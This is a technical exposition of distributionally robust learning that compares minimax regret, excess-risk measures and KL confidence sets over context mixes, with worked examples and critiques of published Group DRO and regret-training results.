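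For rare contexts, B/√n can be too large to be useful. If a context supplies 3.3% of the data and might make up all of the deployment population, B is 30. With 400 samples, B/√n is 1.5, but regret can never exceed 1. The full theorem gives a tighter bound, whose main term is √(σ²/n), where σ² bounds the average squared weight. Because the weights average 1 and never exceed B, σ² is at most B, so the term is at most √(30/400), or 0.27, before the hidden factors. This equals 1/√13.3, where 13.3 is the expected number of examples from the rare context. In effect, the guarantee for a context is about as strong as that context's own examples allow.

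Two of the assumptions fit poorly when the context frequencies are unknown. A confidence set usually contains infinitely many mixes rather than a finite list, and computing the weight q(c)/p(c) requires the true p, which the learner can only estimate.

When the loss is squared error and the model class is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its models, the sampling term improves to order B/n if some model has almost no regret anywhere. Agarwal and Zhang prove that worst-case risk cannot match this rate in general. Regret does better because comparing two models on the same examples cancels most of the noise, whereas an estimate of the risk itself contains all of it.

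Regret is harder to compute, because the learner does not know the lowest achievable risks. The original algorithm solves a complete training problem at every step. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, avoid this by training one extra model for each context alongside the shared model. Each extra model's current loss is used to estimate the lowest risk in its context. The estimate is too high at first, but the error shrinks quickly enough that, for convex problems, the method converges almost as fast as if the learner had known the lowest risks from the start.

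### Averaged excess risk and mixture regret

"Excess risk" has two meanings when several contexts are mixed, and the literature does not always separate them. Osama and colleagues use the averaged excess risk, in which the standard for each context is the best model for that context:

Δ(θ; p) = Σ_c p(c)·[R_c(θ) − min_θ′ R_c(θ′)].

Agarwal and Zhang compare the model with the best single model for the whole mixture. This is the mixture regret:

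M(θ; p) = R(θ; p) − min_θ′ R(θ′; p).

The averaged excess risk is never the smaller of the two. To see why, take the single model with the lowest risk under the mixture. In each context, its risk is at least the lowest risk achievable there. Averaging over the contexts gives

min_θ′ R(θ′; p) ≥ Σ_c p(c)·min_θ′ R_c(θ′).

The mixture regret subtracts the left side from R(θ; p). The averaged excess risk subtracts the right side, which is no larger, so Δ(θ; p) ≥ M(θ; p). The two measures are equal if all the weight is on one context, because both sides are then the lowest risk in that context. They are also equal if one model is the best in every context with positive weight.

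The difference between the two sides is the extra risk from having to use one model for all contexts. It depends on p but not on θ, so the two measures have the same minimiser for a fixed p but can have different ones when the learner guards against several mixes.

For example, let the risk be θ² in context A and (θ − 1)² in context B, so that A favours θ = 0 and B favours θ = 1. The learner knows that the weight a of context A lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Both contexts have a lowest risk of zero, so the averaged excess risk is

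a·θ² + (1 − a)·(θ − 1)² = (θ − (1 − a))² + a(1 − a).

The best single model for the mixture is θ = 1 − a, with risk a(1 − a). Subtracting this from the mixture risk of any model θ leaves a mixture regret of (θ − (1 − a))².

The best model for the mixture has θ between 0.1 and 0.4, depending on a. The learner minimises the largest mixture regret by choosing the midpoint, θ = 0.25. To minimise the largest averaged excess risk, it chooses θ = 0.4 instead. For any θ below 0.5, the averaged excess risk is highest when context B is as common as it can be, at a = 0.6. The best θ for that mix is 0.4, which gives an averaged excess risk of 0.24. For any θ above 0.5, the averaged excess risk is highest at a = 0.9, where it exceeds 0.25.

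| θ | Averaged excess risk, a = 0.6 | Averaged excess risk, a = 0.9 | Mixture regret, a = 0.6 | Mixture regret, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.2625 | 0.1125 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

Choosing 0.4 lowers the averaged excess risk at a = 0.6 by only 0.0225 and raises it at a = 0.9 by 0.0675. The averaged measure leads to 0.4 because every single model does badly on a nearly even mix, and the measure includes that unavoidable loss in the learner's excess risk. Subtracting each context's lowest risk removes the noise within contexts, but not the loss from using one model for contexts whose best models differ.

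If the weight of context A can be anything from 0 to 1, both measures give θ = 0.5. The two measures agree in general when every mix of contexts is possible. For a fixed θ, the averaged excess risk is a weighted average, so it is highest when the worst context has all the weight. The mixture regret is a linear function of p minus a minimum of linear functions, so it is convex in p and also reaches its maximum when one context has all the weight. The two measures are equal at such points, so their maximums are equal. Freni and colleagues prove the result for mixture regret under squared error. For reinforcement learning, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that only policies with nearly the lowest worst-case regret can be near-optimal under every distribution of environments.

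The right measure for a restricted set depends on what the learner could realistically have done instead. Averaged excess risk is the natural comparison if each hospital could have had its own model. If one model has to serve all of them, mixture regret is fairer because it compares the model only with other single models. Averaged excess risk is easier to compute because it needs only one minimum per context. Mixture regret needs a new minimum for every mix, and finding the worst mix means maximising a convex function, which is hard in general. An upper bound on the averaged excess risk also bounds the mixture regret under the same mix, but the reverse does not hold.

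### Tests on subgroups, treatment effects and photographs

Mo and colleagues tested worst-case regret on records of 41,799 kidney-transplant patients from 100 American centres. The task was to predict the time until the graft failed or the patient died. They compared pooled training (ERM), Group DRO, worst-case regret and worst-case explained variance. The last of these subtracts the risk of a model that always predicts zero. On the original data, the four methods had similar worst-case regrets, and pooled training was slightly better than the rest.

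The differences appeared when the researchers altered one centre's data. As they added noise to its outcomes, Group DRO's worst-case regret rose much faster than that of the other methods. When they changed how the patients' characteristics related to the outcome, pooled training (ERM) and the explained-variance method did considerably worse. The regret method roughly matched or beat the best alternative throughout. This supports the theory, but the altered centre already had the largest prediction errors, and there was little reason to abandon ERM on the unaltered records.

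Measuring risk against a fixed baseline can let one group determine the result, much as noise can. Suppose the best slope of a regression line is 2 in one group and 0 in another, and the inputs have the same distribution in both. Maximising worst-case explained variance gives a slope of 0, because any other slope does worse than predicting zero in the second group. Minimising worst-case regret gives a slope of 1, midway between the two groups' best slopes.

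*Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (Zhang, Huang and Imai, 2026) estimates how much a treatment helps people with given characteristics when the effect differs between study sites. It assumes that the effect in a new population is a weighted average of the effects at the sites. Worst-case risk is also of little use here, because it depends on how much individual effects vary. That variance is unknown, since nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Under squared error, regret removes this variance.

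Their solution is a weighted average of the site models, with weights from a small quadratic optimisation problem, so the sites don't have to share individual records. If the sites differ in a single coefficient, the solution sets it halfway between the highest and lowest site values. Researchers who know more about the new population can restrict the weights to a region with finitely many corners, and the method treats each corner as a site. In the example with contexts A and B, the corners are a = 0.6 and a = 0.9, with best models 0.4 and 0.1. The solution is halfway between these models, at 0.25, which is also the mixture-regret answer.

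In microcredit experiments in Mexico, Mongolia, Bosnia and Morocco, the estimated effect on profits averaged $27, $0.18, $54 and $104, respectively. The regret method had the lowest error on eight of 12 artificial populations mixed from these sites. Its largest mean squared error was 687 (a typical error of about $26), against 1,102 (about $33) for pooled training and 5,418 (about $74) for the method with a zero baseline, which put nearly all its weight on Mongolia. Pooled training did best when the population resembled the pooled data or when Morocco, the largest site, dominated it.

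These populations satisfied the method's assumption by construction, so the researchers also held out each site in turn and predicted its effects from the other three. The largest reported error was 1,806 for the regret method, 2,278 for pooled training and 5,194 for the zero baseline, although pooled training had lower error than the regret method on Mexico and Bosnia. However, these figures are hard to reconcile with the estimated effects. A weighted average of the other three sites should miss Mongolia's effect by about $27 or more, a squared error above 700, yet the reported error of the regret method is 44. The errors would make sense if the target in every test had been an effect of about $70, roughly the average over the pooled data. Until someone explains this discrepancy, the artificial populations are the better evidence.

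Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, found a way to minimise worst-case regret under squared error without computing the lowest risk in each context. They train the model h against an adversary, which picks a context c and a function g to make

E_c[2(Y − h(X))·g(X) − g(X)²]

as large as possible. Let h₀(X) be the true average outcome for given inputs. Completing the square turns the expression into

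E_c[(h₀(X) − h(X))²] − E_c[(h₀(X) − h(X) − g(X))²].

The expression no longer contains the noise variance. If the adversary may set g to any difference between two models in the class, its best choice is to subtract h from the best model for context c. The expression then equals the regret of h in that context.

Hastings and colleagues tested a new form of regret training in 2024 on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with four groups defined by hair colour and sex. On the standard data, Group DRO and ordinary regret training both came within 10 percentage points of each group's best accuracy, while the new method fell up to 13.3 points short. On a noisy version, the largest shortfall was 28.9 points for Group DRO and 10 for each of the other two methods. The new method took about seven and a half hours on the standard data, compared with twelve and a half for ordinary regret training,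 but its average accuracy was about three points lower. Freni and colleagues have since extended regret training to random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

### When absolute risk is the right target

If the lowest achievable risk is the same in every context, subtracting it doesn't change which predictor minimises the worst-case average risk, so the learner can minimise risk directly. Agarwal and Zhang accept worst-case risk as a reasonable objective when noise levels are similar.

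Absolute risk is also the right target when harm depends on the level of the risk rather than on whether anyone could have lowered it. Suppose hospitals may use a diagnostic model only if it misses at most 5% of tumours, but one hospital's scanner is so old that even the best model misses 8% there. That model has zero regret at that hospital and still fails the requirement. Minimising the worst-case risk shows whether any model is acceptable at every hospital. If the lowest achievable worst-case risk exceeds 5%, no model is. If the threshold differs between contexts, the learner can subtract each context's threshold, rather than its lowest achievable risk, from the model's risk there.

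If a group's lowest achievable risk is high, that can itself be a reason for concern. This risk depends on the model class and the inputs as well as on chance, and it may be high because the developers never collected the measurements that matter for that group. Regret subtracts the lowest achievable risk, including any part due to missing measurements, so low regret in such a group is not evidence that the model serves it well.

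The kiosk owner can combine the two concerns. To minimise the worst-case regret, the owner stocks about 22.5 portions and earns about 38 less than the best possible amount in either kind of weather. But sunny-day demand never exceeds 20 portions, so with 22.5 in stock the kiosk loses about 13 on an average sunny day. An owner who cannot afford an average loss in either kind of weather can stock at most 20 portions, and stocking exactly 20 gives the lowest worst-case regret within that limit. The kiosk then breaks even on sunny days and earns 80 on rainy ones.

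## How is the confidence set turned into a training objective?

Osama and colleagues choose the θ with the lowest averaged excess risk under the worst mix in the confidence set:

θ̂ = argmin_θ max_{p′ : D(p̂‖p′) ≤ ε} Σ_c p′(c)·Δ̂_c(θ)

Here Δ̂_c(θ) is the excess risk in context c, computed from the training losses. The maximum is taken only over the mixes, so the method treats the estimated risk within each context as exact. Training alternates between finding the worst mix for the current θ and adjusting θ to reduce the estimated excess risk under that mix.

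### The least favourable weights

For a fixed θ, the excess risks are just k numbers, and the worst mix is the one that makes their weighted sum as large as possible. It has to satisfy two constraints: the weights sum to one, and the divergence from p̂ is at most ε. With a Lagrange multiplier ν for the first constraint and λ for the second, setting the derivative with respect to p′(c) to zero gives

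Δ̂_c + λ·p̂(c)/p′(c) − ν = 0,

where λ absorbs the constant that comes from using logarithms to base 2. The least favourable weights are therefore

p*(c) = λ·p̂(c) / (ν − Δ̂_c).

The number ν must be larger than every excess risk; otherwise some weight would be negative or infinite. The closer a context's excess risk is to ν, the larger its weight is relative to its share of the data. Because the weights sum to one, λ equals 1/Σ_c [p̂(c)/(ν − Δ̂_c)].

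That leaves ν. The worst mix lies on the boundary of the set, since a mix in the interior could always move a little more weight to the worst context. Its divergence from p̂ is therefore exactly ε, and substituting p* into the divergence gives

Σ_c p̂(c)·log₂(ν − Δ̂_c) + log₂ Σ_c [p̂(c)/(ν − Δ̂_c)] = ε.

The left-hand side falls steadily from infinity, when ν equals the largest excess risk, toward zero as ν grows. Its slope is proportional to minus the variance of u_c divided by the mean of u_c, where u_c = 1/(ν − Δ̂_c) and both are taken under p̂. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, which can be found by bisection, unless every context has the same excess risk. In that case all mixes are equally bad, and the learner can keep p̂.

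Suppose three contexts supply 80%, 10% and 10% of 1,000 samples, and the current θ has excess risks of 0, 1 and 2 in them. At 99% confidence, the radius is 0.037 bits and ν is about 4.09. The weights become 0.71, 0.12 and 0.17, which raises the average excess risk from 0.30 to 0.46. The second context gains a little weight even though it isn't the worst, while the minimax rule would put all the weight on the third.

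### The gradient step

The weights p* depend on θ, so it might seem that the gradient of the worst-case objective must include the effect of θ on p*. Danskin's theorem, a result about the derivative of a maximum, shows that it need not. If each function inside the maximum is differentiable in θ and only one p′ attains the maximum, the gradient is the one obtained by holding p* fixed:

∇_θ max_{p′} Σ_c p′(c)·Δ̂_c(θ) = Σ_c p*(c)·∇R̂_c(θ)

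This works because p* is already the best choice for the maximiser, so a small shift in p* changes the objective only to second order. The lowest risks disappear from the gradient because they don't depend on θ. Subtracting them affects training only by changing which contexts receive weight.

The full procedure has these steps:

1. Fit a separate θ to each context and record its lowest average loss.
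2. Fit one θ to the pooled data by ERM, as a starting point.
3. Compute the excess risk of the current θ in every context.
4. Find ν by bisection and compute the weights p*.
5. Average the gradient within each context, combine these averages with the weights p*, and move θ a small step in the opposite direction.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until θ settles.

Osama and colleagues' listing begins with the ERM solution and leaves out step 1, but the excess risks can't be computed without that step. With ten contexts, the learner has to train 11 models before robust training starts, which takes almost no compute for logistic regression but a great deal for a large neural network. Each later iteration takes about as much compute as one iteration of ordinary gradient descent on the full data, since the bisection handles only k numbers.

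If the average loss in every context is convex in θ, so is the worst-case objective, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes then approaches the global minimum. For non-convex losses, Osama and colleagues suggest updating θ and p by gradient steps at two speeds, but this leads only to a local equilibrium.

The uniqueness condition in Danskin's theorem fails only when all the excess risks are equal, because the curved boundary of the KL set otherwise gives a single optimum. (With the minimax rule, it fails whenever two contexts tie for worst.) With two contexts, though, the solution may lie exactly where the excess risks are equal. In Osama and colleagues' stock example with 20 samples, the solution approached such a point, a stock of about 25, as they raised the confidence level. A fixed step size can make θ jump back and forth across this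 point, so the learner should shrink the steps or average successive values of θ.

When a small random batch replaces the full pass over the data, the estimated excess risks contain random errors. The worst-case objective is a convex function of these risks, so by Jensen's inequality the errors raise its average value. The worst mix for the batch will partly reflect which contexts happened to have hard examples in it.

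### Two contexts with 90 and 10 samples

With only two contexts, the least favourable weights depend on which context has the larger excess risk, but not on how much larger it is. The kiosk has records of 90 sunny and 10 rainy days. Under ERM it stocks about 11 portions, and the excess risk is far higher on rainy days, so the method gives rain the highest weight that the confidence set allows.

| Confidence level β | Radius in bits | Weight of rainy days | Stock |
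|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 10% | 10.9 |
| 50% | 0.143 | 28% | 12.9 |
| 90% | 0.166 | 30% | 13.1 |
| 99% | 0.200 | 32% | 13.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.233 | 34% | 13.8 |

At 99% confidence, the kiosk earns about 3 less on a sunny day than under ERM and about 10 more on a rainy one. Each rainy day in the records now counts 4.3 times as much as a sunny day, which makes the result sensitive to errors in just ten observations.

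The choice of β hardly matters here either, because the term k·log₂(n+1) again dominates the radius. Even with β set to zero, which requires no confidence, the radius would be 0.133 bits and the rainy-day weight 27%. Osama and colleagues write that the method interpolates between ERM and minimax regret according to the confidence level, but with a fixed amount of data their formula never reduces to ERM.

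The confidence-set method also cannot reach the other end, minimax regret, at any practical confidence level. Minimising the worst-case regret means stocking 22.5 portions. The method would choose that stock only if the weight of rainy days reached about 65%, which requires 1 − β to be around 5 × 10⁻²⁵. A learner who wants something close to minimax regret should set the radius directly or use the minimax-regret rule.

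### The two limits

Osama and colleagues prove that the objective approaches ERM as n grows with β fixed, and minimax regret as β approaches 100% with n fixed. Both results also follow directly from the shape of the set.

In the first limit, the radius ε goes to zero as n grows. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation between p̂ and any mix in the set is at most √(ε·ln 2/2), so it also goes to zero. The worst-case excess risk exceeds the averaged excess risk under p̂ by at most this total variation times the gap between the largest and smallest context excess risks. The averaged excess risk under p̂ is the pooled training loss minus a constant. So if the excess risks are bounded, the objective converges to the ERM objective, up to that constant.

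The bound on the total variation shrinks slowly as the number of samples grows. With ten contexts and 99% confidence, it is 0.28 for 400 samples, 0.10 for 4,000 and 0.04 for 40,000.

For the second limit, the radius goes to infinity as β approaches 100%. A mix that gives the worst context a weight of 1 − δ and divides the remaining δ among the others in proportion to p̂ has a finite divergence from p̂, so it belongs to the set once β is high enough. The objective is then at least (1 − δ) times the largest excess risk and at most the largest excess risk itself. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the objective converges to the largest excess risk.

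Osama and colleagues derive the limits from a formula that splits the objective into the ERM loss and a correction:

Δ̂(θ; p*) = R̂(θ; p̂) + Σ_c p̂(c)·w_c·Δ̂_c(θ) + K

K is a constant, and w_c = p*(c)/p̂(c) − 1 is the proportion by which the method raises or lowers the weight of context c. The paper states that w_c lies between −1 and 1. The lower limit is right, since a weight cannot fall by more than 100%, but the upper limit is wrong. The paper's proof gives w_c = (1 − p̂(c))/p̂(c) for the worst context as β approaches 100%. This is 9 for a context with a tenth of the data, and it exceeds 1 for any context with less than half. In the kiosk example, w_c for rainy days is about 2.0 at 90% confidence and 2.2 at 99%. The mistake does not affect the training procedure, which uses p* itself, but anyone who enforced the stated range in code would cap the weight of a rare context at twice its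 share of the data.

### Three small experiments

Each of the three experiments uses 50 simulated training sets. Osama and colleagues test each model on the mix of contexts that produced the training data (the nominal case) and on the single context where its excess risk is highest (the worst case).

The first is the simulated stock problem with ten contexts, where the average unit cost and the demand both rise from one context to the next.

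| Method | Excess risk, nominal case | Excess risk, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 23 | 105 |
| Minimax risk | 25 | 80 |
| Confidence set | 28 | 60 |

Compared with ERM, the confidence-set method lowers excess risk by about 45 in the worst case but raises it by 5 in the nominal case. Osama and colleagues consider this increase minor, though it is about a fifth. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely the mix is to change.

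The second experiment is a classification task with two inputs and three contexts, with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. Each training set contains 1,000 samples. The first input, x₁, has the same relation to the outcome in every context. The second input is the sum of x₁, an offset a_c that depends on the context, a term that is 2 if the outcome is 0 and −2 if it is 1, and noise. The offset is −8 in the most common context and 0 and 8 in the other two.

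Within a context, the second input helps predict the outcome even when the first is known. Osama and colleagues say it doesn't, but under their own formulas the log-odds of outcome 1 are 2x₁ − x₂ + a_c. A classifier using only x₁ would also have an error rate of at least 13.7% in the middle context, where they report a lowest error rate of 7.42%. Across contexts, however, the second input is misleading, because a model tuned to the common offset is wrong by 8 or 16 units in the others. This explains their finding that the confidence-set method relied more on the first input than ERM did.

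For the minimax-risk baseline, they used the Group DRO algorithm that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They report that the confidence-set method had a much lower worst-case excess error rate than both baselines and a slightly higher nominal one. They show the sizes of these differences only in a box plot.

In the third experiment, a logistic regression classifies handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The researchers coloured each image red or green, and the colour matches the class with a probability that falls from 95% in the first context to 50% in the fifth, where colour does not help. The paper lists six probabilities for the five contexts (one 0.6 and five 0.1s), which add up to 1.1, so one 0.1 is presumably a misprint. There are 900 training samples, and the model's input is the colour and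 four numbers for each image. The lowest error rates range from 5% in the first context, where colour alone is enough, to 34% in the fifth. The confidence-set method again reduced the worst-case excess error with slightly worse nominal performance, this time compared only with ERM. Osama and colleagues dropped the minimax-risk baseline because its algorithm did not find a reasonable solution with their chosen settings.

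These tests are small. The models are a single stock level and two logistic regressions, and only one test uses real data, with artificial contexts. At the radii used, a context with 10% of the data could receive a weight of at most 18% in the second test and 21% in the third, so the gains came from fairly modest reweighting.

The most important missing baseline is minimax regret. It minimises the highest context excess risk on the training data, and the worst-case test measures that same quantity, so it would probably have matched or beaten the confidence-set method on that test. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether the confidence set has any advantage over allowing every mix. It should have one in the nominal case, but the experiments don't measure it. Another useful baseline would have been minimising the worst-case risk over the same confidence set, which would have separated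 the benefit of restricting the mixes from the benefit of subtracting the lowest risks. The minimax-risk baseline differs from the confidence-set method in both respects, and it is scored on excess risk, which it isn't designed to minimise.

### Group DRO with random samples

Most work on larger problems deals with Group DRO, which allows any weights on the contexts. The usual approach treats training as a game. The learner adjusts θ to lower the weighted risk, while an adversary adjusts the weights q to raise it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, describe the simplest version. In each round, the learner draws one example from every context and computes its loss ℓ_c and gradient. It moves θ against the q-weighted gradient and updates the weights by

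q(c) ← q(c)·e^(η·ℓ_c) / Σ_j q(j)·e^(η·ℓ_j),

where η is a step size. Contexts with high losses gain weight round after round, so no single unlucky example decides the outcome. At the end, the learner returns the average of all the values of θ.

For convex losses, the error after T rounds is of order √(log k / T). To come within τ of the lowest possible worst-case risk, the learner needs on the order of k·log(k)/τ² examples, and any algorithm needs at least order k/τ².

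The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues needs only one example per round, drawn from a context chosen uniformly at random. It multiplies the loss and gradient by k to keep the estimates unbiased, but this makes them so variable that the bound grows to k²·log(k)/τ². Zhang and colleagues removed the extra factor of k with a method from multi-armed bandits, problems in which a player sees only the payoff of the option it chose. They draw the context with the probabilities q, so they don't need to reweight the example when updating θ. To update q, they estimate the chosen context's "gain", 1 − ℓ_c, by dividing it by q(c) + γ. The small constant γ keeps the estimate from becoming very large when a context with a tiny weight is drawn.

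*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) allows the number of examples to change from round to round, such as when human reviewers have time for only a few cases. One example comes from a context drawn according to q, and any others come from different contexts chosen at random. With r examples in every round, the error after t rounds is of order √(k·log(k)/(r·t)), so the total number of examples needed to reach a given error is the same for any r. The learner can also stop at any round and use the current average, without fixing the number of rounds in advance.

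The bound can be lower if only a few contexts are ever candidates for the worst. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that the adversary can then ignore the other contexts much of the time, and that the number of candidates largely replaces k in the number of examples required.

These results assume that the learner can always draw fresh examples. With a fixed dataset, it can use variance reduction. It occasionally computes the exact gradient over all the data, and in between it uses random examples only to estimate how the gradient has changed. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* to reduce the computation from k·log(k)/τ² to k·√(n̄·log k)/τ, where n̄ is the average number of examples per context. This is an improvement when τ is below about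 √(log(k)/n̄), or 0.05 for ten contexts with 1,000 examples each. For losses between 0 and 1, the average loss in a context with 1,000 examples can have a standard error of up to 0.016, so optimising more precisely than that mostly fits random variation in the sample.

In *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, Manoj and Patel (2026) handle linear regression by solving a series of weighted least-squares problems. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their method needs about k^(1/3)/τ^(2/3) of these solves, where τ is now the relative error, while a standard interior-point method needs √k. With 1,000 contexts, their method is faster only for relative errors above about 18%. If the regression has just 20 coefficients, 20 replaces 1,000 in their formula and the threshold falls to about 2.5%.

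They also offer another way to move between average and worst-case performance, which is to raise each context's root-mean-square error to a power s and minimise the average over contexts. With s = 2, this is the ordinary average with equal weight on every context, and as s grows it approaches the worst case. Once s exceeds log₂ k, where k is the number of contexts (about 3.3 for ten contexts), the objective is already nearly equivalent to the worst case up to a constant factor. Unlike the radius of a confidence set, s has no connection to the amount of data.

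The convex theory does not cover neural networks. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) extends variance reduction to a class of non-convex problems and gives Group DRO as an application. But however good the optimiser, the choice of context weights makes no difference if the network fits every training example perfectly, because its training loss is then zero in every context.

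Sagawa and colleagues showed this in 2019 on the CelebA photographs, where the rarest group was blond men. With standard settings, ERM and Group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy in their worst group. With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, which stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% for Group DRO and 37.8% for ERM, while average accuracy was 93.5% and 95.8%, respectively. Excess risk has the same weakness, because the estimated excess risks are also zero when the network fits the training data perfectly.

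### Excess risk at larger scale

The only change needed to use excess risk in the game is to subtract each context's lowest risk from its loss before the adversary updates the weights. In their excess-risk paper, Zhang and colleagues timed their method, which uses one extra model per context, against the older method of Agarwal and Zhang, which solves a full training problem in every round. On artificial data with six contexts, in which 5% to 30% of the labels were wrong, the newer method took 255 seconds to reach a worst-case excess risk of 0.05, and the older one took 1,471. On census records of 48,842 people in six groups defined by race and sex, the newer method took 20 seconds to reach 0.03, and the older one took 142.

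Group DRO was faster still, because it needs no extra models. On the artificial data, it had lower risk in the two noisiest contexts, and the excess-risk method had lower risk in the other four. If training k extra models takes too much compute, Zhang and colleagues suggest training a single reference model and subtracting its risk in each context instead. This takes less compute, but the result depends on how well the reference model does in each context.

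With a fixed dataset, the learner can again follow the order of steps in Osama and colleagues' method. Yu and colleagues first estimate the lowest training loss in each context, then subtract these estimates from the contexts' losses and solve the resulting game. This takes nearly the same amount of computation as Group DRO.

Any method that draws one example from each context per round can leave most of the data unused when contexts differ greatly in size. In the census data, the largest group had 26,656 people and the smallest 364 after the researchers set aside test records, so a learner that uses each record only once has to stop after 364 rounds. Zhang and colleagues instead draw from each context in proportion to its size, about 73 records from the largest group for each one from the smallest. They also multiply the excess risks of larger contexts by larger factors, since the learner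 can estimate those risks more precisely. For smooth convex risks, the sampling error in each context then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that context's own sample size, up to a limit. On artificial data with unequal context sizes, the weighted version did about as well as the unweighted one in the smallest context and better in all the others.

All these algorithms let the adversary put its entire weight on one context, which corresponds to β = 100%. A variant by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to using a restricted set. It minimises the average of the K highest context risks, which is the same as capping every weight at 1/K, so a single outlier cannot dominate. The cap is the same for every context, whereas the KL set accounts for how common each context is and how many samples it has.

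A learner could keep running averages of the excess risks and recompute p* from them every few hundred steps, which would make the confidence set practical for large models with little extra computation. The averages would smooth out much of the noise in small batches but would lag behind the current θ, and the convergence results above don't cover running averages combined with infrequent updates of p*.

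## What do such sets guarantee, with and without distribution shift?

If the confidence set contains the true p, the worst-case risk over the set is an upper bound on the model's true risk. This bound holds after training as long as the mix of contexts stays the same. If the mix changes, the bound is guaranteed only if the set also contains the new mix, and more training data can make that less likely by shrinking the set.

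### From coverage to a bound on the risk

Suppose the mix at deployment is the same p that produced the training data. With probability at least β, the confidence set contains p. Whenever it does, every θ satisfies

R(θ; p) ≤ max_{p′ : D(p̂‖p′) ≤ ε} R(θ; p′),

because p is one of the mixes competing for the maximum. The inequality holds for all θ at once, so it also holds for the θ̂ that the learner chose by looking at the same data. The worst-case value that the learner computes for θ̂ is therefore an upper limit on its true risk, with probability at least β. The same argument works for the averaged excess risk, with the context excess risks in place of the R_c.

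For example, the kiosk's records show ten rainy days in 100. At that rate, stocking 11 portions earns about 27.2 a day on average. The two-context bound gives 99% confidence that between 3% and 22% of days are rainy. Stocking 11 portions earns more on a rainy day than on a sunny one, so the worst mix in the set is 3% rain. Under that mix, the kiosk earns about 25.5 a day, so the owner can be 99% sure of earning at least that on average.

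An upper limit on risk does not show that the model is close to the best one, but a learner that minimises the worst-case risk also has a bound on its mixture regret. Suppose every mix in the set is within a total variation τ of p̂. If the set contains p, then every member is within 2τ of p. The worst-case risk of the best model for p is then at most 2τ·G above its true risk, where G is the gap between that model's highest and lowest conditional risks. The learner's model θ̂ has a worst-case risk no higher than this, so its mixture regret is also at most 2τ·G. For ten contexts, 400 samples and Agrawal's radius, this is about a third of G, which is a fairly weak guarantee.

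Both steps treat the conditional risks as known. In practice, the learner has only training losses, which tend to underestimate these risks because the learner chose θ̂ to make the losses small. The confidence level β does not account for this error.

### Covering p is more than one model needs

The upper bound on a model's risk can hold even when the set misses p, because many mixes give the model the same risk. For a fixed model, let D* be the smallest divergence D(p̂‖p′) over all mixes p′ that give the model its true risk. The bound fails only if D* is larger than ε. Since p is one of these mixes, D* is never larger than D(p̂‖p), and with many contexts it is usually much smaller.

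Kuhn and colleagues trace the statistics of D* to the empirical-likelihood theory that Art Owen developed from 1988 on. For large samples, 2n·D* has approximately a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, whereas 2n·D(p̂‖p) has k − 1 degrees of freedom. They differ because the error p̂ − p can point in k − 1 directions, but only its component in one direction changes the model's risk. The 99th percentile of the chi-square distribution is 6.63 for one degree of freedom and 21.67 for nine, so with ten contexts the learner can use a radius less than a third as large.

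Suppose one common context supplies 70% of 400 samples and nine rare contexts supply the other 30%. A model with an error rate of 5% in the common context and 20% in each rare one has an overall error rate of 9.5% under the estimated context distribution p̂.

| Basis of the radius | Radius in bits | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square, one degree of freedom | 0.012 | 10.4% |
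| Chi-square, nine degrees of freedom | 0.039 | 11.2% |
| Agrawal | 0.077 | 11.9% |
| Formula of Osama and colleagues | 0.233 | 13.7% |

The smallest of these sets contains the true p only about one time in three, yet its upper limit on this model's error rate holds in more than 99% of large samples. (The exact figure is close to 99.5%, because half of the 1% of failures are cases in which the true risk is below the whole range, which does no harm.)

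The saving grows with the number of contexts. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, show that for a small radius ε, in nats, the worst-case risk exceeds the risk under p̂ by about

√(2ε)·σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's conditional risks, weighted by p̂. If ε is a chi-square value divided by 2n, this margin is the square root of that value times σ/√n, the standard error of the estimated risk. With one degree of freedom, the margin is 2.6 standard errors, as in an ordinary 99% interval. A set that covers p needs 4.7 standard errors for ten contexts, 11.6 for 100 and 33 for 1,000. With only two contexts, the two radii are the same, so the kiosk owner gains nothing.

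A trained model is not fixed in advance, since θ̂ depends on p̂. Kuhn and colleagues report a 2019 result by Henry Lam that addresses this dependence for the lowest achievable risk, min_θ R(θ; p). The learner computes the lowest achievable risk for every mix in the set and takes the smallest and largest values. Under suitable regularity conditions, the interval between them contains the true lowest risk with a probability that approaches β as n grows, and one degree of freedom is enough. John Duchi, Peter Glynn and Hongseok Namkoong extended the result to a wider class of divergences in 2021.

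These are large-sample results, so they are least reliable when some contexts have very few samples. A learner who wants upper limits that hold for all θ simultaneously, perhaps to compare many models on the same data, needs a larger radius. The right number of degrees of freedom is then between one and k − 1, depending on how many independent ways the conditional risks can vary across models.

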